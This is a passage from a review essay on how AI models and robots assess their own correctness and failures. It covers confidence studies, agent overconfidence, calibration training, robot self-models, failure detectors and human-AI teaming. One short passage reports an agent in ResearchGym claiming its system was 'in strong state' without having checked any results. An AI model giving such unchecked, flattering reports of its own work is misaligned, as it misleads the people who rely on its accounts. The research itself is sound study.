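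The ratings also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break in one layer explained 38 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues, who work for Gemma's developer, call this a second-order evaluation, which in neuroscience means a separate computation that assesses a decision. Singh and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the representation must be about another internal state. The representation here may only be about how well an answer fits a question.

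The evaluation may also not meet Lindsey's internality criterion. It draws on the tokens of the answer, which the researchers had supplied as text, and it could work the same way if Gemma had not written them. Changing the activations from which Gemma produced the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. Gemma may therefore be rating its own answer as it would rate anyone else's. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in any stronger sense.

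If a model judges its own answers in that way, another model should be able to judge them equally well. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that this is generally true. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer an exam question correctly, given only the question, and its predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2 per cent of the time. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more about the subject matter. A small model trained on the past results of eight others had a sensitivity 0.265 higher than that of Llama 3 70B's own confidence.

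Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that such comparisons can hide a real advantage. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a probe on one model's activations can predict another model's mistakes by predicting its own model's. They trained probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they looked only at questions that one model got right and another got wrong, a probe on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions and none in mathematics. The factual advantage grew with depth in the network, which fits the idea that the probe detects whether the model has retrieved a fact.

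This is the best evidence here that a model contains private information about its own correctness, but the advantage is small, and researchers found it using a probe. Kumaran and colleagues' interventions show that a model's stated confidence draws on a real internal evaluation. It is unknown whether that evaluation uses the private information.

### Results on single questions

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions, asking for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Sensitivity, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, ranged from 0.498 for the tiny Gemma 3 1B, no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. A user given one right and one wrong answer from Opus would choose correctly about four times in five by trusting the one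 with higher confidence.

The models' confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects, with an average score of 0.750, and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). An overall score can hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, so a nurse would have more reason than a chemist to trust its confidence. However, that run was incomplete, and Cacioli warns that most profiles of single models are unreliable.

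A model's sensitivity can improve without the model becoming less confident when it is wrong. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.771, up from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B, mainly because it correctly answered 82.6 per cent of the questions that the older model had confidently got wrong. Its confidence in the remaining errors was about the same. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35 per cent of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but its confidence in the rest was 7.9 points lower on average, which looks more like better monitoring.

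The form of the question matters too. Twenty of the models had also taken a test that asked them to keep or withdraw each answer, and their sensitivity on that test did not correlate with their sensitivity when rating their confidence. This is hard to reconcile with a single, general ability to sense one's own doubt. The findings come from one independent researcher, who had to retract a striking result from his first version because his software had filled in 980 missing confidence values for one model.

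The range of scores was similarly wide on medical questions. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5 nano, from 108 forced-choice trials each. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.873, so a model's age and price do not reliably predict its score.

### Forecasts and verdicts on long tasks

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, has to judge a whole course of action. Its user may want a forecast before the work starts, a warning while it is under way, or an assessment at the end.

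In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first had models predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among the Claude models.

They then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. The tasks were chosen so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It became more cautious in general but got no better at picking out the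 tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and roughly broke even.

Language models judge their chance of success less well on larger programming tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks that typically require changes to several files. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished work. The copy could read the files but not run tests.

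| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the work did not improve the estimates of success and may have made them worse, though with 100 tasks the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the forecast was 45 per cent because the model might lack information about an exact setting in the Chromium browser. After reading the code, which was tidy but failed, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82 per cent.

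Drops in confidence during a task were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell over the course of 97 per cent of tasks, by similar amounts whether it went on to succeed or fail. A user who stopped the agent whenever it lost confidence would have stopped attempts that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. For GPT, the instruction merely lowered every estimate. Correcting the original estimates statistically, as in the example with 200 answers, reduced the error to 0.01. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on the failures than on the successes, which would be a gain in sensitivity, but the difference was not statistically significant.

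These weak verdicts contrast with the 0.85 that Li, Yu and colleagues found at the end of research tasks. The models in that study rated their own work in the same conversation, with every search still in view, while Kaddour and colleagues used fresh copies as reviewers. The tasks also differed. A model doing research can check a name against each clue in the question, whereas code can look right and still fail a hidden test. Either difference might explain the gap, but nobody has yet tested them separately.

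Even in research tasks, early confidence was a poor predictor of success. Halfway through, no confidence measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the task was 90 per cent complete. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. An agent's confidence in a line of search does little to predict the result if the agent later abandons that line. On one set of questions, 86.8 per cent of attempts included at least one explicit change, and the average number of changes was 8.5. The researchers found that letting an agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence was low, worked better than interrupting it.

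Agents also make optimistic claims without being asked while working. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes one that called its system "in strong state" just after changing the code or starting a job, without having checked any results. The system's average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method the agent was trying to improve on.

### What training does to confidence

Preference training gave OLMo the ability to report injected concepts, but it tends to damage calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) describes an early explanation, which is that this training "collapses" the range of answers a model gives, so the model repeats one answer with more certainty than its accuracy warrants.

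*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why base models are calibrated. Suppose that, on some kind of question, a base model gives the same answer in 70 per cent of samples, but that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. The model could predict its training text better by making that answer slightly less likely. Training to predict text should remove errors this easy to correct, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. The paper proves parts of this argument and leaves others as conjecture.

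The theory implies that calibration will fail after post-training, which optimizes for a different goal, and when a model reasons step by step, because it cannot predict its answer before working it out. In tests of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, only base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably calibrated. These tests measured confidence by repeated sampling, so they do not show that a base model could accurately tell a user how confident it is.

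*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes poor calibration to how developers train and test models. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only improve a model's score. Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, and they may adjust their confidence to agree with a user's beliefs.

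Training can also improve confidence if developers reward it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports raising sensitivity to about 0.75 in models of every size it tested. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its confidence that it would finish the task. The reward was

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

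where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p. The agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating.

On simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no drop in the agent's success rate. In separate training on recorded attempts, sensitivity rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. An agent could achieve much of that rise without self-knowledge, because long attempts usually fail. In two of the environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained agent.

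Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was much worse at telling whether the current attempt was going well. It had mostly learned its own track record, which helps people decide which tasks to give it but is little help in deciding when to step in.

### Rewarding the group

These methods require somebody to score the agent's confidence or label the situations where it needs help. In *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) labelled situations by comparing an agent's chosen actions with the correct ones, then trained the agent to mark when it should act at once, reconsider or look something up. On household tasks, Llama 3.1 8B trained this way scored 84.3 while looking things up for 15 per cent of its actions. Among rival methods that used outside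 knowledge for every action, the best scored 77.6.

*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) does without the labels by using a method called collaborative self-play. Three copies of one model, Gemma 2 9B, answer a question together. One copy receives the question, has no tools and asks the other two for help. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other can search PubMed, a database of medical abstracts. Each helper may search, give a firm answer or hedge by marking its answer as uncertain. The asker then chooses what to give as the final answer. All three copies receive the same reward, which is the quality of that answer minus a small penalty for each search.

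Helpers get no reward for hedging, but the group loses if one helper's confident mistake is chosen over another's correct answer. Eisenstein and colleagues analyse a simplified game with two helpers. Helper i is right with probability αᵢ if it searches and answers firmly, and with probability β if it guesses and hedges. Searching lowers a helper's payoff by δ. The asker prefers a firm answer to a hedged one and otherwise picks at random.

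When α₁ = 0.8, α₂ = 0.3, β = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, and both helpers search, the asker picks the better answer only half the time, and each helper receives 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. If the second helper hedges instead, it receives 0.80 and the first receives 0.75, so the helper with the wrong database does best by admitting that it is unsure. The only stable arrangement is for the first to search and the second to hedge, and a firm answer then signals the better source. If α₂ were 0.75, it would also be stable for the weaker helper to search and the stronger one to hedge. The helpers therefore learn honest signals from the game only if their tools are clearly better at different questions.

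During training, the model attempted each question 32 times. The researchers identified the sequence of actions with the highest average reward and trained the model on the best example of that sequence, which guarded against learning from lucky guesses. When they tested the model alone, it used search on at least 97 per cent of questions before training. After training with the PubMed tool, it searched on 23 per cent of biomedical questions, and its score hardly changed, from 0.577 to 0.568. On general questions, for which PubMed is the wrong tool, its score rose from 0.112 to 0.235 as the model stopped relying on irrelevant results.

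The most informative test changed the game slightly by letting the asker see which helper had sent each answer, so it could learn which database to trust and ignore the hedges. Task scores hardly changed, but the trained model's choice between answering and hedging became a much poorer guide to whether it was right. The model's signals had therefore been reliable because the asker needed them.

Training the model directly to answer when it would be right and hedge when it would be wrong gave slightly better calibration, but the model then searched too little on unfamiliar questions about obscure subjects. On those questions it scored 0.373 with the Wikipedia tool, compared with 0.434 after self-play. The experiment tested one fairly small model on short factual questions with two search tools. It does not show whether the model learned to notice when its memory was failing or only which kinds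 of question it tends to get wrong.

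## Whether robots can sense their bodies and their own failures

A robot has encoders that measure its joint angles and sensors for motor current, temperature and battery charge, whereas a language model has no built-in measure of its own uncertainty. Motor current shows how hard a motor is working, because an electric motor draws more current to deliver more torque.

In Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, proposed calling a robot self-aware if it monitors some internal property and responds appropriately when that property changes. A robot that stops work to recharge when its battery runs low meets this definition, but one that only measures its charge does not. Winfield deliberately kept the definition minimal. Nobody knows how to build a sentient machine, but a robot can be useful without sentience if it senses its own faults and stops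 safely.

No single sensor is enough to determine whether a robot's body is damaged or worn, or which limbs are its own. The robot has to infer these things by combining readings, and for that it needs an expectation of what the readings should be. An encoder measures the joint and not the limb beyond it, so if the forearm is bent, every angle can be correct while the hand is in the wrong place. If an elbow motor suddenly needs more current for a familiar movement, the cause may be a worn bearing, a heavier load or a person holding the arm. A camera image may include several arms, and no sensor identifies which one belongs to the robot.

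### Predicting one's own movements

A self-model supplies that expectation. The robot sends a command to its motors, predicts the result and compares the prediction with what its sensors report:

e = s − M(s₀, u)

Here s₀ is the sensed state before the movement, u is the command, M is the self-model's prediction and s is the sensed state afterwards. Noise makes the error e vary around zero. If the error stays large in one direction, the body no longer matches the model, and the robot adjusts M until its predictions fit again. The robot can then plan its movements with the revised model.

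Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built the classic example, a four-legged robot described in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). The robot had to work out its own structure. It made a movement, recorded the sensor readings and generated several models of its body that could explain them. It then chose a movement for which the models predicted different results, so that the outcome would rule some of them out. It used its best model to find a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a different gait.

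The robot had no sensor for a missing leg, but it could infer the loss because its movements no longer had the effects it predicted. Choosing informative movements could also help explain the elbow motor's abnormal current. Putting down the load would return the current to normal if the load was the cause, but not if a bearing had worn out.

In later work, the self-model is usually a neural network that learns from the robot's movements. Two 2025 studies co-authored by Lipson report that robots with such models could detect damage and adapt to it. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Yuhang Hu and colleagues trained a robot arm's self-model on short videos of the arm moving. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, they used only a camera mounted on a walking robot with 12 joints.

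Unlike Singh and colleagues' bimetallic strip, a self-model is a representation, because the robot uses it as a stand-in for its body when it plans. However, it is not a second-order representation, because it represents the robot's body rather than another of the robot's computations.

A robot also can't tell from a prediction error alone what caused the error. A robot can adapt to damage without reporting it, so one that compensates well may keep walking on a damaged leg without the people around it noticing.

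### Which body is the robot's own?

The 2025 study of the arm assumed that the robot was the only body in view. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints that shared the scene with a second body. The robot had no description of its own shape and no labels for the figures. A camera about two metres in front of the robot showed its body from the outside.

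A segmentation program first cuts the two figures out of each image as silhouettes. One neural network then turns the robot's joint angles and heading into a short list of numbers, f, and another turns each silhouette k into a list of the same length, gₖ. The similarity between them is

sₖ = f · gₖ

and the system picks the silhouette with the higher value.

During training, the only clue is timing. The joint angles at a given moment fit one of the two silhouettes in the image from that moment, but they probably fit neither silhouette in an image from another moment. Training therefore strengthens the match between joint angles and the image taken at the same time, and weakens the match with other images. Within an image, each silhouette counts towards the match with a weight of

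wₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where τ is a small number that lets the better-fitting silhouette dominate. A bystander moves independently of the robot's joints, so the bystander's silhouette cannot improve the match. The weight gradually shifts to the robot's own.

The table shows the percentage of images in which each method chose the right body, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The general-purpose models received the same scene and joint angles.

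| Method | Beside a person (real robot) | Beside an identical robot (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained system | 99.69 | 99.50 |
| Same system with equal weights | 75.09 | 95.78 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 77.02 | 48.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91 | 59.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05 | 61.67 |

The score for the real robot is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system could do well just by learning to choose whichever figure looks like a robot. Winfield made a similar point about mirror tests in the Robohub article. A robot could pass one by comparing the camera image with a stored picture of itself, so an observer has to examine the mechanism as well as the result.

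The test with two identical robots rules out that shortcut, but it took place only in simulation, and the researchers made the pairs by combining silhouettes from separate sets of simulated recordings. The method's accuracy also depends on its settings. It fell from 99.69 to 93.40 per cent when they lengthened the lists from 16 numbers to 32, and to 89.74 per cent when they stopped scaling the silhouettes to a common size.

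The system also ignores where a figure stands, so it could not distinguish two identical robots that held the same pose and faced the same way, as machines on a production line might. Like Bongard's robot, it could then choose a movement to tell them apart, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

In one respect this is a clear case of privileged access. The robot can tell that it is receiving a particular set of joint readings, while a bystander who sees two identical robots cannot tell which one is receiving them. But a technician who copied the readings to a laptop could run the same program and get the same answer. The robot would then fail Song and colleagues' standard, like the battery gauge.

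Chen and colleagues used the chosen silhouettes to train a three-dimensional self-model, which estimates the points in space that the robot's body occupies for any set of joint angles. They measured how well its predictions overlapped with the robot's true outline, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.902, as high as one trained on outlines known to be correct. The score fell to 0.867 when they replaced 10 per cent of the training silhouettes with those of the other body, and to 0.107 when they replaced half. The models trained on these mixed silhouettes included body parts that the robot did not have, where the other figure had stood.

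The self-model was good enough for simple tasks. The real robot brought its hand within 100 millimetres of a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts, and reached the lamp through a hole in a board in 10 of 14 attempts. But the self-model describes only geometry and cannot predict whether the robot will fall over. The researchers had to support the robot while it imitated a person's whole-body movements.

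### A language model infers what it is

The general-purpose models in the table had trouble matching joint angles to a picture. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave such a model a broader task. They connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to a small wheeled robot. The model received the robot's position, speed and acceleration, the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions, a camera image, and a summary of its earlier answers. For each set of readings, it had to state what it was, how large it was, how it moved and what surrounded it.

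Gemini first described itself as a "static sensing unit" but soon settled on better descriptions, such as a mobile indoor robot navigating a gym or warehouse. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 required the exact model of robot, its answers about its identity averaged 3.27 and those about its movement averaged 3.37.

These scores are hard to interpret, partly because the judge was also Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tested model's answers about size averaged 3.14, although it estimated the robot's length at 240 millimetres, less than half the actual 541. The judge scored estimates only on whether they were plausible for such a robot.

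The researchers tried not to reveal the answer. They replaced robotics terms with neutral ones, so that a laser scanner became "proximity to obstacles", and used a deliberately absurd sample answer, a blue flying whale. But the prompt still contained clues. It listed the sources of information, and few things other than robots and vehicles produce regular readings of position, acceleration and distance to obstacles. It also told the model always to give an estimate and never to answer "unknown". According to the paper, the identity field was for a type of individual, "for example, a robot, a car or a human being", so if the prompt used the same words, it contained the right answer.

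Gemini's training text could have supplied the rest, because it presumably includes many descriptions of indoor robots with exactly these sensors. The model's errors fit this explanation. Without the camera, its identity score fell to 1.66 and it repeatedly described itself as an inspection drone holding a fixed position. That was a reasonable guess from such readings, but the machine was on the ground.

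A navigation program drove the robot, so Gemini also could not compare its own commands with their results, as Bongard's robot had done. Anyone who read the same log could have made the same inference. A simple control would be to leave Gemini connected to the wheeled robot but send it readings from a different machine. If Gemini then described the other machine, it would be interpreting data, not detecting its own body. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used a single robot and left comparisons between robots to future work. Their experiment shows only that a language model can often recognise a robot from its sensor log, though they see the results as a step towards artificial selfhood.

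Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that multimodal language models need more than cameras and motors, which provide external embodiment, or interaction with the surroundings. They also need internal embodiment, the continuous monitoring and regulation of one's own state. A person's body must keep its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits to stay alive, so signals about them differ in kind from signals about the outside world. Multimodal language models have no such quantities to regulate and no drives that arise from them, and they process words like "heat" and "hunger" without ever being warm or needing food.

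Kadambi and colleagues link this lack to the models' difficulty with human movement. When they showed a model a slightly rotated pattern of dots marking a human figure, it answered that the dots looked like a constellation. They propose giving models internal variables to keep in balance and testing how well the models do so.

Their description fits a language model on a server but fits a robot less well. A working robot has to keep its battery charge within limits, and Winfield's recharging robot does this. The evidence from dot figures also supports the argument only weakly, because Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised them much better than Gemini 2.0 without acquiring any bodily needs. And a drive does not seem necessary for a true report, since a robot can state its charge correctly whether or not it has anything resembling hunger.

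### Alarms that read the control network

A robot with a sound body can still fail at its task. According to Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, vision-language-action models succeed in as many as 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they have trained on, but in only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. These networks produce movements and do not normally say how the work is going. Gu and colleagues therefore built a detector that reads a network's last-layer activations at every step and computes a failure score. In one version the score is

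s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

where eₜ stands for the activations at step t, g is a small trained network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Suspicious steps therefore add up. The training data are recordings of successful and failed attempts, labelled only by how they ended.

The idea came from a two-dimensional plot of the activations of one such model, π₀-FAST, as it worked on ten simulated household tasks. Activations from failing attempts gathered in one region of the plot, whatever the task. In one attempt, the activations entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

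To decide how high the score must rise before the alarm sounds, the researchers used conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from past cases. Suppose an engineer has 99 successful attempts and notes the highest score in each. If the next successful attempt is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places in the ranking. With the threshold at the 90th of the 99 scores, it has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. Gu and colleagues apply the same principle to the whole course of the score, with a threshold that changes over time:

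δ(t) = μ(t) + h(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of successful attempts at step t, and h(t) is a margin wide enough to keep false alarms at the chosen rate.

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. It also holds only if new attempts resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful when the robot takes on a new task. False alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of the five sets of tasks.

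The better version of the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks in simulation, compared with 0.74 for the best rival method. Measures based on the probabilities of the model's output tokens scored at most 0.62.

Gu and colleagues also had to keep the detector from relying on how long an attempt lasted. In one of the simulators, a successful attempt ends early while a failed one runs until time is up, so length alone would identify every failure. The researchers therefore compared all attempts at a task over the same number of steps. Hathidara encountered the same problem with language-model agents.

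Results on a real robot arm were much weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. No method scored above 0.64 on tasks it had not seen, and the activations of failing attempts no longer formed a separate group. They suggest that the real failures were too varied to share one signature.

In simulation, the alarms could come early, potentially before a human observer judged that the attempt had failed. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, which a person standing beside the robot could also have seen.

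### Unfamiliar states and changing plans

Recordings of failures are expensive to collect, and making a robot fail can be dangerous. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do without them by combining two signs of trouble. One is that the network's activations are far from those it produced on its training data. Their measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d = maxᵢ (fᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (fᵢ − μᵢ)

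The network plans several movements at a time, and fᵢ is its last-layer activation for the i-th movement. The average of that activation over the training data is μᵢ, and Σᵢ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the activation usually vary together. If the activation were a single number, d would be the square of its distance from the average in standard deviations, so a value three standard deviations away would give 9. Dividing by the usual variation makes a deviation count for more where the activations are normally steady. Taking the maximum over the movements lets a single unfamiliar one trigger the alarm.

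The other sign is inconsistency between successive plans. The robot carries out only the first part of each plan before making a new one, so the rest of the old plan overlaps in time with the new one. The detector measures how far the two plans disagree about the hand's position, relative to how far the hand is due to move. It smooths this measure over time because a single change of plan may be justified, but constant changes suggest that the robot is failing. The alarm sounds if either sign's measure crosses its threshold.

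Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real tasks with two models, using about 80 attempts for each combination of task and model. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures the detector catches. The area ranged from 0.63 for one model on a task with cups to 1.00 for the other on a kitchen task.

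The warning-time score is the fraction of the attempt that had passed when the alarm sounded, combined across thresholds, so lower is better. A missed failure counts as a full attempt. On a task with a mixer, the detector scored 0.11 with one model, compared with 0.14 to 0.34 for three methods that need much more computation. Both measures depend on how often the robot fails, so they can be used to compare detectors on the same task but not to compare different tasks.

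These results are not directly comparable with the 0.64 on Gu and colleagues' real arm, which looks much worse. Seligmann and colleagues had trained their robots on the tasks they tested, whereas the 0.64 is for tasks that were new to the detector. The measures of accuracy also differ.

Changing plans revealed failures where a robot moved jerkily, while the distance measure was better at detecting when a robot repeated the same failed action or fell back on a default movement. The detector can miss a robot that confidently stops too soon or ignores an instruction, because its activations and plans may both look normal.

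Seligmann and colleagues also tried a detector called RAPT, which works like a self-model. It predicts the next position of the hand and gripper from earlier positions and commands, and flags a failure when the error is large. It did well on a drawer task but poorly on the kitchen task, where its accuracy with one model was 0.52, compared with 1.00 for the researchers' own detector. This is probably because an arm can move exactly as predicted and still miss the cup. A robot with good proprioception may therefore still not notice that it has failed a task.

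### Warning before it is too late

A failure alarm is of little use if it comes too late to save the attempt. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (October 2026), Rogers, Lin and Brown measured warning time against a point of no return. They ran the model OpenVLA 500 times on the ten simulated tasks, and about half of the attempts succeeded. For failed attempts in their test set, they returned the simulator to various moments and let the model try four times from each. The point of no return is the moment after which none of these tries succeeded.

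Their predictor uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. Like the transcoders in the Gemma study, it is meant to make the activations easier to interpret. Before the point of no return, the predictor separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. The margin of error is wide, from 0.62 to 0.79, because only 25 failures were suitable for the comparison. The next table shows the results at three alarm thresholds, in attempts of at most 520 steps.

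| Alarm threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

At the lowest threshold, a supervisor would receive an alarm in most of the attempts that were going to succeed. At the highest, two thirds of the failures would pass the point of no return without a warning. That point is only an estimate, because four tries is a small sample. It also reflects only whether this model could recover, and a person who took over might still rescue the task.

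The features give some idea of what the predictor responds to. Feature 480, for example, was associated with a robot staying nearly still close to the object it was supposed to pick up. Of the 30 attempts where this feature was most active, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks. Rogers and colleagues had another model describe what the robot was doing when features became active, then tested whether the descriptions predicted the features' activity in new clips. The AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features. Rogers and colleagues regard the features as markers of success or failure, not as causes.

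Some of the predictor's success may come from recognising difficult tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts to put a book in a caddy, but only 12 per cent of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. A predictor that only detected the moka pots could forecast failure before the arm had moved. Three of the five features most closely linked to failure were most active in the moka pot task. The AUROC was already 0.68 in the first 80 steps, and the comparison before the point of no return matched attempts by time but not by task. Hathidara's agent had likewise learned mainly which tasks it tended to fail.

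### Does the robot know that it is failing?

In all three studies, a separate program reads the network's activations and raises the alarm. Van Duijn and colleagues warned that information a probe finds in a layer may play no part in what the network does, and the robots' behaviour suggests that this is often true here. In two of Gu and colleagues' examples, the robot missed the object it was trying to grasp. The detector raised an alarm, but the control network still carried out the placing movement with an empty gripper.

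It is also unclear whether the activations represent how well the attempt is going or only what the scene looks like. Rogers and colleagues took activations from the network's first layer and averaged them over the parts that encode the camera image. The first layer does little processing of the image, so the predictor may be relying on what is visible in the video, such as a stationary gripper beside a pot. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, failing π₀-FAST robots often moved their arms into strange positions and out of the camera's view, which alone could explain why the activations from different failures looked alike. Comparing each detector with a similar one that receives only the camera images would help settle this, but neither study's main tests include that comparison.

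OpenVLA also keeps no record of earlier steps. It chooses each movement from the current image and the instruction alone, so it cannot detect that it has been trying to grasp the same pot for a minute. The predictor, a program outside the control network, can detect this because it averages the activations over 40 steps.

The distance measure in VLA-FAIL leads to the same conclusion. A large distance means that the current activations are unlike those from training, but engineers calculated the averages and covariances after training and stored them separately, where the control network cannot access them. The network may produce unusual activations in an unusual situation without representing the situation as unusual.

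A robot senses its battery charge through a separate gauge, so a separate failure detector could arguably count as part of the robot too. If the alarm makes the robot stop or hand over control, the machine as a whole meets Winfield's definition of minimal self-awareness. But the alarm covers only the kinds of trouble its builders measured, so it may not go off when the robot smoothly performs the wrong task.

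Researchers could test for a stronger kind of self-monitoring by activating or changing features inside the control network, as they have done with language models. Rogers and colleagues cite work by Aiden Swann and others in which changing individual features in a vision-language-action model altered how the robot moved. If activating a failure feature during a good grasp made the robot stop and check its grip, the control network would be using that feature as information about its progress. If the robot only froze, the feature might be part of the faulty movement itself. None of the three detector studies reports such a test.

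## What self-assessment changes when an AI works with one person

A confidence score or a failure alarm helps a person only if it leads to a better decision, such as checking an answer or taking over the controls. Researchers use the term "self-assessment" for the estimate a system gives its partner of how likely the system is to succeed at a task. The value of this estimate depends on both how good it is and what the person does with it, so experiments with people can produce different results from tests of the system alone.

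### When the less accurate AI is the better partner

Suppose a radiologist is right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of case and can consult one of two AIs. AI A is right 80 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. She does best to follow it every time, which gives her 80 right answers in 100 cases.

AI B is right only 75 per cent of the time. It is "sure" in 60 of 100 cases and gets 57 of those right (95 per cent). It is "unsure" in the other 40 and gets 18 right (45 per cent). If she follows B when it is sure and decides the other 40 cases herself, she gets 28 of those 40 right. With B's 57, that makes 85 right answers, five more than with the more accurate AI.

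B's advantage depends on how often she is right herself. Below 57.5 per cent, her own answers would not make up for B's weaker ones, and she would do better with A. Above 95 per cent, neither AI could help her. The advantage also depends on how she uses B. If she accepts half of the answers B is unsure of, she gets 80 right, the same as with A. If she accepts all of them, she gets only 75.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out the general case. They call it an inversion scenario when an AI with lower accuracy but better metacognitive sensitivity makes the person more accurate. In their model, the AI gives a confidence score on a continuous scale, and its scores are higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. The distance between the two averages, in units of the scores' spread, is d. A larger d means better sensitivity. The person should follow the AI whenever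 its score is above a switch point, the score at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the person. The share of right final answers is then

P = h · [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ · [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit h − logit θ)/d − d/2

where h is the person's accuracy, θ is the AI's, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and logit x stands for ln(x/(1 − x)). The first part of the sum covers the cases below the switch point, where the person decides and is right with probability h. The second part covers the cases where the AI's score is above the switch point and its answer is right.

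No inversion is possible if the person is only guessing. Such a person should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy counts.

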